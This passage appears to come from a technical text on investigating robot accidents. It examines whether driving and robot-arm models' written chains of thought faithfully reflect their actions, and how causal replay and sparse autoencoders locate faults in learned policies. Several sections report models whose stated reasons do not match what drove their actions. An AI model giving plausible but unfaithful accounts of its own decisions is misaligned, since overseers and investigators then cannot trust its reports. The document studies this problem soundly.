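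A witness who calls a robot shy may have seen it back away, stop two metres short of her or take a long time to answer. The cause could be a wide safety margin, a faulty distance sensor or a poor microphone. "Aggressive" could mean that the robot was fast, loud or too close. In Rose's case, the paramedic said the robot was moving about "aimlessly". He had seen it going between the living area and the kitchen, which could have been a search routine. An investigator who accepted his description might not think to check. It is better to ask witnesses where the robot was, how fast it moved and what it did next, and then compare their answers with the log.

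If a robot is lifelike enough, a witness to an accident might not realize it is a robot. Many witnesses see an accident for no more than about two seconds. Salvini and colleagues cite work by the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro in which people who saw an android with small, natural movements for about that long could not tell that it wasn't human.

Investigators shouldn't just translate words like "shy" into distances and speeds, however, because a witness may have acted on what she believed about the robot. Salvini and colleagues give the example of someone who explains her action by saying the robot "did not want" her to do otherwise. If a woman walked into a robot's path because she thought it was shy and would back away, her false belief helped cause the collision. Investigators should include that belief in the why-because graph, and the robot's designers should find out what gave her that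 impression.

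## Whether a robot's stated reasons are its actual reasons

Several recent VLAs write out reasons without being prompted to. Before choosing a movement, they generate a few sentences about the scene and what to do in it, which researchers call a chain of thought. A recorder can store this text with the images and commands, so an investigator might find the sentence "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down", time-stamped just before the car braked. The example comes from Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*.

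This looks like the logged reason that level 4 of the IEEE draft requires. It also has an advantage over an answer to an investigator's question, because the model produced it before there was an accident to explain. But the time stamp shows only that the sentence came before the braking, and the car may have braked for another reason.

### Plausible, useful and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it would convince a reader who knows the situation. It is useful if producing it, or learning to produce it, makes the robot act better. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call this "functional". An explanation is faithful if it reports the process that actually produced the action.

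Suppose a car slows down when its camera image shows a pedestrian stepping off the kerb and, further ahead, a van with its brake lights on. The explanation "I am slowing down for a pedestrian" is plausible, because drivers do slow down for pedestrians. If the driving policy responded only to the brake lights, the explanation is unfaithful. It could still be useful, since training the model to describe pedestrians may have made it better at processing street scenes. If the policy had braked for a shadow, "I am slowing down for a shadow" would be a faithful explanation, although most readers would think it a bad reason.

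An investigator can check by erasing the pedestrian from the recorded images and running the policy again. This is the counterfactual test applied to a stated reason. The policy produces a new movement and a new text, so there are four possible results:

| New movement | New text | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The car still slows | Mentions a pedestrian | The pedestrian made no difference to either |
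| The car still slows | No pedestrian | The text depends on the image, but the car would have slowed anyway |
| The car doesn't slow | Mentions a pedestrian | The pedestrian affected the movement, but the text is a poor guide to what is in the image |
| The car doesn't slow | No pedestrian | The pedestrian affected both |

If the car still slows after the pedestrian is erased, the pedestrian alone may also have been enough to slow it. This is overdetermination, as with the burning aircraft, and the investigator would have to erase the van too. If both the movement and the text change, the pedestrian may have affected them separately. To find out whether the text influenced the movement, the investigator has to leave the pedestrian in the image and change the text.

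Manalu and colleagues edited both the camera images and the stated reasoning of four driving VLAs. They erased objects from the images with a program that also removes shadows and reflections, and discarded scenes where some trace remained, such as the red glare from an erased car's tail lights. In the reasoning, they made changes such as "nudge left" to "nudge right". A model may react to any change of wording, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. In all four models, changing the meaning moved the planned path much less than blacking out the cameras did. They conclude that the stated reasoning is only weakly connected to the driving.

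Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, found a clearer effect in one of the same models, Alpamayo 1.5, a driving VLA from Nvidia. In one scene, the car approached a yellow left-turn arrow, but the model's text called for acceleration because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the researchers substituted a text that mentioned the arrow, the planned path slowed towards a stop. They also built a program that steers the model towards accurate statements as it writes, which reduced the collision rate by 30.4 per cent on 300 difficult simulated drives.

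These results are compatible. Blacking out every camera is a drastic change, and a shift that looks small by comparison may still determine whether a car stops before a junction. The text may also have little effect in most scenes and a large effect in a few. An investigator therefore can't rely on an average and has to run the test on the scene in which the accident happened.

### Better driving without better reasons

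Foutter and colleagues compared the driving model Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. Developers first train such a model to imitate examples that include written reasoning, then reward it for driving well. For 200 driving scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning differed in substance and whether it fitted the scene. The researchers separately measured which version planned a path closer to the recorded one.

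Reinforcement learning often improved the car's path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The car's sideways position improved most reliably when the reasoning also improved. But when the reasoning was similar before and after training, the car's position along the road improved about as much whether or not that reasoning fitted the scene.

Foutter and colleagues call the connection between reasoning and driving inconclusive, which seems right. They divided the 200 scenes into six categories, so some may contain only a few scenes. The annotator also judged how good the text was, not how much it influenced the driving. A model could write bad reasons and still follow them.

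To measure the reasoning more systematically, Foutter and colleagues split each output into parts. They start with the camera image, o. The model then produces a description of the scene, z₁, a justification, z₂, a chosen manoeuvre such as "yield", z₃, and a planned path, a. For any two parts, R is 1 if they are consistent and 0 if they aren't. The consistency of the whole is

F = R(o, z₁) × R(z₁, z₂) × R(z₂, z₃) × R(z₃, a) × R(z₂, a)

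A single inconsistency makes F zero. If the text describes a pedestrian, gives a reason for slowing down and selects "yield", but the path speeds up, R(z₃, a) and R(z₂, a) are both 0.

Foutter and colleagues call a policy faithful if each part determines the next and the image affects the path only through the text. They argue that F must be 1 for such a policy. An unfaithful policy can also have an F of 1, because all five pairs may be consistent even if the policy computed the path directly from the van's brake lights. A consistency check can therefore expose some unfaithful explanations, but passing it doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful.

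An explanation that fails the check can still be the robot's actual reason. The proof assumes that a description generated from an image will agree with it. Suppose the software mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, produces the text "pedestrian ahead", and brakes because of that text. R(o, z₁) is 0 because there is no pedestrian, yet the text correctly states why the car braked. Accident investigators who discarded every text that contradicted the image would lose some of the best evidence of a perception error.

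Foutter and colleagues then trained a critic, called Pinocchio, to judge whether each pair is consistent. It learned from judgements by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they used its scores as a reward when training a driving model. They tested the result on about 20,000 scenes from Germany:

| What reinforcement learning rewarded | All five pairs consistent | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 27.7% | 6.12 |
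| Accurate paths | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Agreement with expert reasoning | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Accurate paths and Pinocchio's score | 61.4% | 4.32 |

The reported improvements in faithfulness of 4 and 18 per cent are the percentage-point differences between 61.4 and the two scores above it. They measure consistency, so they don't show that the text had more influence on the driving. Nearly four in ten outputs still contained an inconsistency. Gemini also did the final scoring, so the training may partly have taught the model to write what Gemini scores highly. On a sample of 100 outputs, Gemini agreed with most human annotators in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the pair. Rewarding accurate paths alone also raised consistency by almost 16 points, so driving and reasoning can improve together.

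Foutter and colleagues also used an image generator to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio responded properly in both its reasoning and its path in about five scenes (7.6 per cent), compared with about three (4.6 per cent) for Alpamayo. The reported 1.6-fold improvement is therefore a difference of about two scenes.

Scored separately, the Pinocchio-trained model's path responded properly to the hazard in 31.8 per cent of scenes, and its reasoning in only 18.2 per cent. In at least nine scenes, the path took account of a hazard and the reasoning did not, as one would expect if the policy was using the image without relying on the text. The opposite also happened. When the researchers added a cyclist to one scene, Alpamayo generated text saying it would yield, but planned a path that steered without slowing down.

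### Text before the action and text after it

A language model normally generates its output piece by piece, and each piece can depend only on what came before. Reasoning generated after an action therefore cannot have influenced it. An investigator can check the design documents or the log to see which came first.

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), by Lin, Zhou and colleagues at the carmaker Li Auto, compares the two orders of reasoning and deciding, "think-then-act" and "decide-then-explain". In one task, the model had to use signs and arrows to choose a direction in an underground car park. In another, it had to plan a path to a target on an open road.

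The first test replaced a think-then-act model's reasoning while keeping the image the same. One replacement was a fixed text that always recommended going right. The other was the model's own text with the direction words inverted, so that "turn left" became "turn right".

| Reasoning given to the model | Direction score (F1, out of 100) | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 72.14 | 1.83 m |
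| Fixed wrong text | 11.84 | 2.00 m |
| Its own, with directions inverted | 16.80 | 1.88 m |

The text largely controlled the choice of direction but hardly affected the path. Inverting direction words may have had little effect on the path because some path texts contained none. But the fixed text replaced the reasoning in every case and still added only 17 centimetres to the error.

Lin and colleagues think the inverted texts show that the model follows the conclusion of its reasoning and doesn't merely copy words. The experiment can't distinguish the two, because a model that copied "turn right" from the text would fail in the same way. In one example, the altered text still cites a left-turn sign for the elevator but concludes that the car should turn right. A model that turns right after this text is responding to the words "turn right", not to the sign cited as the reason. To test whether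 the sign mattered in the original decision, an investigator would have to erase it from the image and see whether the model still concluded "turn left".

A decide-then-explain model selects an action before it generates an explanation, much as the shoppers chose their stockings before giving reasons. Lin and colleagues list the explanation's contribution to the action as 0.00, which follows from the design without any experiment. The explanation might still influence the next action if the model keeps it in memory. It might also be correct, since the same network produced the action and the explanation from the same image.

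Developers have good reasons to prefer models that decide first and explain afterwards. In the car park, decide-then-explain scored 74.50, compared with 72.14 for think-then-act and 73.49 for a model trained without reasoning. Training on explanations apparently helped, even though the explanations could not influence the actions they explained. Deciding first also saves time, because the car can stop generating once it has a direction. The reasoning averaged 130 tokens (words or parts of words) and a direction took three, so the car has its answer about 44 times sooner.

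Lin and colleagues suggest skipping the explanation when speed matters and generating it for purposes such as safety audits. Auditors should know that the explanation played no part in the robot's decision.

The two models differed in both training and order, so the order alone may not explain the higher score. Lin and colleagues mention testing a think-then-act model in reverse order but give no results. They do report scores for a model trained on an equal mixture of both orders, which were 71.71 when it reasoned first and 74.04 when it decided first. Their driving data are also proprietary, so outsiders can't fully check the figures.

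The mixed model also shows that reasoning can come before the answer and still have little influence on it. Lin and colleagues measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell when they replaced the reasoning with meaningless padding. For directions, it fell by 1.81 in the think-then-act model but by only 0.31 in the mixed model when it reasoned first. For paths, it didn't fall at all in the mixed model.

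In *DeepThinkVLA*, Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that training made a similar difference for a simulated robot arm. When they changed the physical conditions, the success rate fell by 32.0 percentage points for a model that had learned to write reasoning only by imitation, and by 31.6 for a model without reasoning, so the text seems to have played no real part in the model's performance. After reinforcement learning, the reasoning model lost 24.4 points, or 27.7 when the researchers hid the reasoning from it. The text therefore accounted for 3.3 points of the 7.6-point reduction in the loss.

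Some statements in a robot's reasoning text may affect its actions more than others. When Karnik and colleagues steered the same arm model's reasoning, the share of correct claims about whether the gripper was holding an object rose from 69.3 to 90.2 per cent, but the arm completed hardly any more tasks. By contrast, *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports that when this model was given a corrupted instruction, restoring the reasoning it would have produced from the correct one recovered 47.8 percentage points of lost success. This may be because the cameras already show what the gripper is holding, whereas a robot with a corrupted instruction may have only the reasoning text to identify its goal. If so, an investigator could give more weight to the goal named in the log than to statements about the grip.

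### Plans that the movements do not follow

A robot can also write a correct plan and then do something else. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated arm told to put alphabet soup and butter in a basket. The arm's text plan was to pick up the soup, but it picked up the cream cheese. On one set of familiar tasks, the plans were always correct, and most failures arose when the model turned a plan into movements.

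When a robot's movement doesn't achieve what its plan describes, Wu and colleagues call this mismatch the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap". A plan and a movement can also match without the plan having influenced the movement, so closing this gap wouldn't by itself make the plan a faithful explanation.

A mismatch between plan and action is still useful to an investigator. If the plan names the soup and the gripper goes to the cheese, teaching the model to write better plans probably won't help. But the correct plan doesn't show that the whole policy identified the soup, because the part that controls the gripper may have ignored the plan and mistaken the cheese for the soup in the image.

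Wu and colleagues reduce the mismatch between plan and action by having the model propose ten sequences of movements for each step of the plan. A simulator predicts where each would lead, and a vision-language model checks whether the outcome fulfils the plan. The robot executes the first sequence that passes. This improved success by up to 15 per cent on tasks that combined familiar steps in new ways. However, the predictions came from the same simulator as the tests, and a real robot would need to use a less accurate way of predicting outcomes.

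This design also gives the plan a known effect on the movement, because the robot rejects sequences that don't fit the plan. If the recorder keeps the rejected sequences and the checker's verdicts, an investigator can explain why the robot chose one sequence over the others, but not why the model proposed those ten.

### What an investigator may infer from the text

An investigator who finds a chain of thought in a log should first establish how the robot's design uses it.

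| Design | What the log supports without further tests | What to test before inferring more |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the action | The text could have influenced the action | Change the text and keep the images; separately, erase the object that the text gives as the reason |
| Text after the action | The text did not influence that action, though the reason it gives may be right | Erase the object and see whether the action changes |
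| Plan with a check on the movements | The checker judged that the chosen movements fitted the plan | Change the plan and see which movements pass; repeat the check on the rejected ones |

Like other replays, these tests need the original software and inputs and many repetitions. For comparison, the investigator should also test a paraphrase that keeps the text's meaning. If the car stops braking when the pedestrian is removed from the image, the investigator can name the pedestrian as a cause of the braking. If it also stops braking when only the text changes, the investigator can report that the text helped produce the action.

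After many accidents, investigators want to know why a robot did not act. Suppose a car hit a pedestrian, and its log contains the text "the road is clear" just before a command to keep going. The investigator can replace the text with "a pedestrian is crossing, so I will stop" and run the policy again on the same images. If the car now brakes, the false text was probably part of the cause, and the developers need to find out why the model produced it. If the car keeps going, correcting the text would not have saved the pedestrian, and the investigator has to look for the fault inside the network.

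## Finding the cause of one failure inside a learned policy

Someone who looks inside a network after an accident may want to know what it generally represents, such as whether some part of it responds whenever a person is in view. Or they may want to know which part caused this particular failure. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity in the learned hospital cart's network that appears whenever a patient is in the corridor. If the pattern was present just before the collision, the network had a signal it could have used to stop, but the investigators still don't know why the cart kept going.

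Philosophers distinguish general causal claims, such as "Smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about one event, such as "David got cancer last year because he had smoked heavily for 30 years". Halpern (2015) uses examples like these in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* and calls the second kind actual causality.

Ko (2026) argues in *From Concepts to Actual Causes* that mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, mostly supports general claims, whereas explaining an accident requires a claim about one event. Ko calls this the "concept-malfunction gap" and blames it more on the questions researchers ask than on their tools. The practical aim is to find which part of the model to repair, since retraining all of it is expensive and may leave the fault in place.

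### Backups and degrees of responsibility

Lawyers call the counterfactual test from why-because analysis the but-for test, and a factor that passes it is a but-for cause. The test gives the wrong answer when a backup cause would have produced the same result. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if hers hadn't. Suzy's throw therefore isn't a but-for cause, even though it broke the bottle.

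Halpern's solution is to hold some of the facts fixed. Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. If we keep that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw isn't, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not he throws. The analyst may hold things fixed only at their actual values. Earlier versions of the definition also allowed other values, and critics found cases where those versions gave poor answers. Halpern doesn't claim to have proved his version right, and thinks the most anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

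The burning aircraft at Warsaw is a slightly different case, because the impact and the fire both damaged it. Neither passes the test alone, even if we hold the other fixed. If we remove both, the aircraft is undamaged, so the two together are the cause and each is part of it.

Some causes have more backups than others, so Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* introduced a degree of responsibility. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote became decisive, so each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1/(5 + 1), or 1/6. After a vote of 6 to 5, each supporter's degree is 1. The six supporters' degrees then add up to 6, so these numbers aren't shares of a whole, unlike the 33 per cent of responsibility that a jury assigned to Tesla.

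The score also isn't a moral judgment. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of them knows who it is. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. The degree of blame, a separate measure that accounts for what they knew, is 1/10 for each of them.

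### Ko's causal question

Ko applies these definitions to the inside of a robot's policy. The components are the internal parts an investigator can alter, such as single neurons or groups of them. The context u contains the starting state, the instruction and the random seed. The context, the policy and a simulator together determine everything that happens in the run. φ is the failure, such as a gripper coming too close to somebody's hand, and M is the causal model of the whole run.

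Let X be a set of components and x the values they had. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

1. X = x and φ both occurred in the run.
2. There is another value, x′, and a set of other components, W, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w*] ¬φ. In words, if X had been x′ and the components in W had kept their observed values, w*, the failure would not have happened.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

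If W is empty, X is a but-for cause. A component's degree of responsibility is 1/k, where k is one plus the smallest number of other components that the investigator has to change or hold fixed before the failure depends on that component. A but-for cause scores 1, a cause with one backup scores 1/2, and a cause with ten backups scores 1/11.

An investigator's question then has four parts: the components to change (X), their new value (x′), the components to hold fixed (W) and the result to look at (Y). Ko considers the question well posed only if it meets four conditions:

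- X can include components at any step of the run, because errors can build up over time.
- Some sequence of observations could really produce x′. Otherwise the failure may disappear only because the change has put the network into an impossible state.
- The investigator searches for W afresh in each accident, because the backups may differ.
- Y is whether the failure still happens when the run continues to its end. The robot's next movement is not enough.

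Good evidence supports the last condition. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) describes a policy that received camera images and an instruction but no readings of the robot arm's own position. On recorded demonstrations, its movements were about as accurate as those of the full policy, so an investigator who compared single movements would have found nothing wrong. But when the policy controlled a simulated arm, it succeeded in only 18.2 per cent of attempts on one set of tasks.

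The researchers then restarted failed runs from exact snapshots. The full policy succeeded in 94.4 per cent of those restarted just before the grasp and 91.7 per cent of those restarted at the grasp, compared with 5.6 per cent for the policy without arm readings. This counterfactual replay test shows that the missing readings mattered in nearly all of these failures. But comparing policies with and without an entire input is much easier than finding one faulty component among thousands.

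### A robot two metres from a person

Ko works through an imaginary robot that drives at 1 metre per second towards a person 2 metres away. The run counts as a failure if the robot comes within 0.3 metres. Three components determine its acceleration, a:

- The hazard signal, h, is 1 when a person is in view and triggers braking.
- The suppressor, s, blocks this braking while the robot is carrying out a task. It is 1 throughout.
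- The drive, g, speeds the robot up whenever its speed, v, falls below 1 metre per second.

The formulas are a = −2h(1 − s) + g and g = 4 × max(0, 1 − v). In the accident, h and s are both 1, so the braking term, −2h(1 − s), is zero. The robot never slows down, so g is also zero. It covers 1.7 metres in 1.7 seconds and comes too close.

If the investigator sets s to 0 for the whole run, the robot brakes, but the drive pushes harder as the robot slows. At 0.5 metres per second, g is 4 × 0.5 = 2, which cancels the braking exactly. The robot continues at half speed and comes too close after 3.3 seconds, so the suppressor isn't a but-for cause.

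In the actual accident, however, the drive was at 0 throughout. If the investigator sets s to 0 and also holds g at 0, the robot stops in about half a second, after moving roughly 25 centimetres. The suppressor is therefore an actual cause. Its degree of responsibility is 1/2, because the investigator had to change one component and hold another fixed. If engineers repaired only the suppressor, the robot would still drive into people's space, but more slowly.

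Ko compares this result with what existing methods would find:

| Method | What the researcher does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Looks for internal activity that matches "person in view" | Finds h, but not why the robot didn't brake |
| Visual attribution | Hides the person in the camera image | No change, because s blocks braking anyway |
| Activation patching at one step | Sets s to 0 once and reads the next acceleration | Full braking, but if the run continues, the failure comes only 0.1 seconds later |
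| Activation patching at every step | Sets s to 0 throughout | Failure at 3.3 seconds, so s appears not to be a cause |
| Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction | Test a hypothesis about the network by substituting values from other inputs | Also miss s, because they don't search for backups |
| Steering | Pushes s down by an adjustable amount | No possible amount prevents the failure |
| Ko's question | Sets s to 0 and holds g at zero | s is an actual cause, with responsibility 1/2 |

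The example is a little unfair to the existing methods. Patching at one step points to the right component, although it gives a false impression of what a repair would achieve. Patching at every step leaves the robot moving at a steady half speed. A competent engineer would notice this, look for what was keeping it moving and, with only three components to check, soon find the drive. In a real network the backup could be anywhere, so Ko's method would be more useful there, but nobody can currently carry it out.

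Ko criticises other methods for using unrealistic internal values, but Ko's own answer, though correct, also depends on an unrealistic combination, a slow robot with an idle drive. This is impossible in this policy because the drive always responds when the robot slows down. Ko acknowledges the problem and says that such a verdict becomes weaker as the replay departs from what really happened. In a large network with many backups, the replay might depart quite far.

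### Scaling up from three components

Ko reports no experiments on real policies, so nobody yet knows how well the method works on them. The most obvious obstacle is the search for backups, because even thirty other components give more than a billion combinations to hold fixed. Ko expects real policies to have millions of candidates, so investigators would need a way to shortlist them.

Investigators would also need to shortlist the components that might be at fault. Ko suggests an "action lens", a tool that translates internal activity into the movement it would lead to. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) uses a similar tool. Its researchers recorded one successful run per model, stopped at each point where the policy chose new movements, and compared the movements forming inside the network under different instructions. They did not let the altered runs continue, so this method could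 help find candidates but not meet Ko's last condition.

Other researchers have applied actual causality to robots with methods that don't require access to the network. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) applies it to a simulated self-driving car on an obstructed track. *Robot Pouring* (2025) describes an analysis of drone failures, including crashes, in which researchers checked Halpern and Pearl's conditions against logged events and sensor data. Investigators can use these methods to identify causes such as a sensor reading or an obstacle, but not to find which part of a learned policy to repair.

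Ko also assumes that a deterministic simulator can replay the accident exactly. This is seldom possible with real robots, as Du and Chen's difficulties even with software suggest. If the replay varies, the investigator has to ask how much a change reduces the probability of failure. *Robot Pouring* uses a probabilistic form of actual causation to explain why a robot spilled what it was pouring, and *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) also deals with systems that behave partly at random. Neither addresses a simulator that uses the wrong values for friction or the weight of a cup.

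Finally, even a successful search would be hard to verify, because nobody knows the true internal cause of a natural failure. Ko proposes planting faults and backups in a network, much as Pathak and Krishna produced their own grasp failures. The planted faults would have to resemble natural ones, and researchers probably couldn't check that until they had found some natural ones.

### Sparse autoencoders

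These methods require components that an investigator can treat separately. Single neurons are poor candidates because a layer represents more things than it has neurons. Each neuron therefore helps represent many things, each of which is spread over many neurons. Researchers call this superposition.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to separate the mixture. It takes the list of numbers that one layer of the policy produces, x, and rebuilds it from a dictionary of "features". Each feature is a direction, u, multiplied by a strength, α:

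x̂ = b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ

Here x̂ is the rebuilt list and b is a constant. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + … + αₘ). The first term penalises inaccurate copies, the second penalises having many features switched on at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Training doesn't specify what the features should mean, but researchers hope that each will correspond to one recognisable thing, such as a grasped bowl, because that is often a compact way to describe what the layer is doing.

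In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) trained such dictionaries on OpenVLA, an open-source VLA. The layer they used produces 4,096 numbers at each position, and their dictionary has 16,384 features, of which about fifty are active at a time. For one group of tasks, the activity rebuilt from these features missed 19.5 per cent of the variation in the original, and 22.3 per cent when objects started in new places. A fault could lie in the part the dictionary doesn't capture.

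### How MIND names and tests features

Ahmed and colleagues call their method MIND. Before looking at any feature, they drew up a list of concepts. Some describe the situation, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe what the policy is about to do, such as "gripper closing next". In simulation, the simulator labels every frame with the concepts that are true. A feature gets a concept's name if it meets three requirements:

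- The concept is true at least 90 per cent of the times the feature fires.
- The feature fires on at least 5 per cent of the occasions when the concept is true.
- The feature has fired at least 50 times.

The name then has to pass again on runs that weren't used to choose it. For OpenVLA, these included a task new to MIND. None of the alternatives Ahmed and colleagues tried on OpenVLA, including single neurons and a dictionary for an untrained copy of the network, produced a name that passed.

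Because the requirement is only 5 per cent, a feature named "bowl grasped" may be inactive during most grasps. Its inactivity is therefore weak evidence that the policy failed to represent a grasp, unless other features for the same concept were also inactive.

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether the policy uses a feature by holding that feature at one and a half times its highest normal strength while the robot was running. For 12 of 14 movement concepts on OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction from between 0 and 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent. Random changes of the same size had little effect.

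In π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, turning up a feature named for movement in one direction made the arm move that way less often, in 6 per cent of steps compared with 36 per cent normally. The feature reliably predicted the movement but pushed the arm the opposite way. Ahmed and colleagues trace this to how π0.5 encodes its decisions, because internal directions they had fitted using labels showed the same reversal. An investigator who assumed that an active feature had caused the movement it was named for would have got the effect backwards.

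### Good alarms and poor diagnoses

MIND's alarm tracks which named features are on, how long they have been on and how often they switch. It combines these into a score and goes off if the score stays high for three frames. Ahmed and colleagues measured its accuracy by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

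MIND's AUROC was 0.991 on π0.5 in simulation. An alarm that used the activity of all the layers, without naming any of it, scored 0.988, a difference too small to matter. But MIND caught slightly more failures, 99 per cent against 95, and raised half as many false alarms.

A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then writes a short diagnosis from the record of named features. In one OpenVLA run, the alarm came at step 66, which was 32 steps after the attempt had gone wrong. The features for closing the gripper had come on repeatedly and no feature for a grasped bowl ever had. The diagnosis accordingly describes repeated decisions to close the gripper without a lasting grip. This sounds like the explanation an investigator wants, but the diagnoses often name the wrong type of failure:

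| Policy and tasks | AUROC, named features | AUROC, all activity | Correct diagnoses | Correct by a simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 of 19 | 4 of 19 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.89 | 0.91 | 9 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 | 4 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| π0.5, simulation | 0.991 | 0.988 | 33% | 36% |
| π0.5, real robot, stove | 0.70 | 0.74 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

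The simple rule assigns a failure type from the same record without a language model. On the Spatial tasks, MIND separated failures from successes almost perfectly but misdiagnosed 17 out of 19 failures. Its accuracy in detecting failures therefore gives an investigator no reason to trust its explanations of them.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the record lacks the concepts needed to tell one type of failure from another. The language model isn't the main cause of the problem, since on OpenVLA 85 to 89 per cent of its answers about matters such as the grasp agreed with the record. Adding concepts to the record might help, but simple linear methods did not detect the relevant stages of the task in the part of π0.5 that generates actions.

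The physical robot was a Franka arm with a six-jointed hand. In one task, it had to put a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot, and it failed in 11 of 19 attempts. MIND's main alarm scored 0.70, with a margin of error that included chance. The best of several alternative alarms scored 0.84 and caught 8 of the 11 failures, with one false alarm in the 8 successes. It typically went off two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. Ahmed and colleagues had specified all the alternatives beforehand, but picking the best one afterwards still makes the result look better than it is.

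Diagnosis was again weaker. The hand hid the lid in three of the stove failures, so the researchers could score only eight. The model identified the right failure in three of those eight when its record contained only the best feature for each concept, and in one when the record contained every named feature. It often confused a lid that the robot had never grasped with one it had failed to place, because features for holding the lid had activated briefly when the hand was empty. In a second task, stacking cups, the model correctly diagnosed 4 of 10 failures but classified at most 2 of 8 successes as normal.

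These numbers come from very few attempts, and the recordings were short. Because the operator stopped failing attempts early, only 9 to 14 per cent of their frames showed the failure, compared with about 65 per cent in the OpenVLA simulations. A real accident may also leave only a second or two between the first error and the harm.

### Explaining an alarm and explaining a failure

MIND ranks concepts by how much they raised the alarm score and labels the top ones "responsible". This differs from Ko's sense of responsibility, because a feature can raise the score if it usually accompanies failures, even if it didn't help cause this one. Ahmed and colleagues alter features in running robots to check what a feature does in general, but they don't replay a failed attempt with the suspected feature changed to see whether the robot then succeeds.

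An investigator could combine the two methods. If MIND's record suggests that the gripper closed too early, they could replay the attempt with the gripper-closing feature switched off until the hand reaches the bowl, and look for backups if the attempt still fails. Because of the reversal on π0.5, they should first check whether the feature promotes or inhibits closing.

Two related methods come closer to such a test because they intervene during the failing run. *FailPatch* (2026) alters the policy's internal activity when it resembles activity associated with failures. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) predicts the type of failure and, for some types, moves the arm a short distance before the policy resumes. In one example, after this movement, a robot that would have left a mug on the table put it on the shelf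 as instructed. This shows that the movement was enough to prevent the failure, but not what was wrong inside the policy.

MIND also needs data that an investigator may not have. It needs labels for the concepts, which on the physical robot came from the arm's joints, sensors in the hand and software that located objects in the images. It can't name a feature after a concept that nobody listed. It also needs the network's internal activity, which investigators can get only if the robot stored it or if they can run the same network on the recorded inputs.

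### How many features are general

An investigator can interpret a feature more confidently if it has responded to the same kind of event in many other runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) called such features general, and called features memorised if they were tied to a particular run or scene. They found few general features. In one layer of π0.5, 32 of 2,044 features were general after training on LIBERO, a small collection of simulated tabletop tasks. After training on DROID, a much more varied collection of real robot recordings, 104 of 2,046 were general. In a layer of OpenVLA, 8 of 1,775 were general.

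Some of the general features had clear effects. When Swann and colleagues strengthened one that was normally active above an object before a grasp, the simulated robot hovered over the object and didn't pick it up. Strengthening another made it skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. But many features that looked just as clear had weak or unpredictable effects.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the counts are low because of how Swann and colleagues did the analysis. For each moment, Swann and colleagues averaged the activity for all parts of the image and all words of the instruction into one list, which could blur features together. Ahmed and colleagues kept the activity for each part and word separate. They also object that people named Swann and colleagues' features by looking at the runs in which the features fired, and never tested the names on other runs.

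Swann and colleagues averaged the positions because storing every one for a single layer would have taken about 3.5 terabytes for 2,000 runs. They also tried separating them partially, with one list for each camera and one for each word, and found those features harder to interpret. This result doesn't refute Ahmed and colleagues, because they also separated the parts of each image.

Swann and colleagues say they probably undercounted general features. They labelled 30 features by hand for each training collection and used a simple classifier to sort the rest, mainly by how many runs a feature appeared in and how often it switched on. One feature switched on when the robot grasped a metal, glass, paper or plastic lid, and did so in 116 of the 135 runs whose instructions mentioned a lid. The classifier still counted it as memorised, because few runs involved lids and the feature switched on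 only once in each. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) has since adopted the same four measures, along with others, so it may share some of this bias.

The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because they count different things. The lid feature could pass MIND's test if "holding a lid" were on the list of concepts, because a name has to hold in only five runs. By Ahmed and colleagues' figures, at most 59 of the 16,384 features in an OpenVLA dictionary kept their names when objects started in new positions, which is less than 0.4 per cent and slightly below Swann's 8 in 1,775. General features for things that aren't on the list would raise that share, but nobody knows how many there are. Ahmed and colleagues have shown that a policy contains more usable features than Swann and colleagues found, but not that such features are common.

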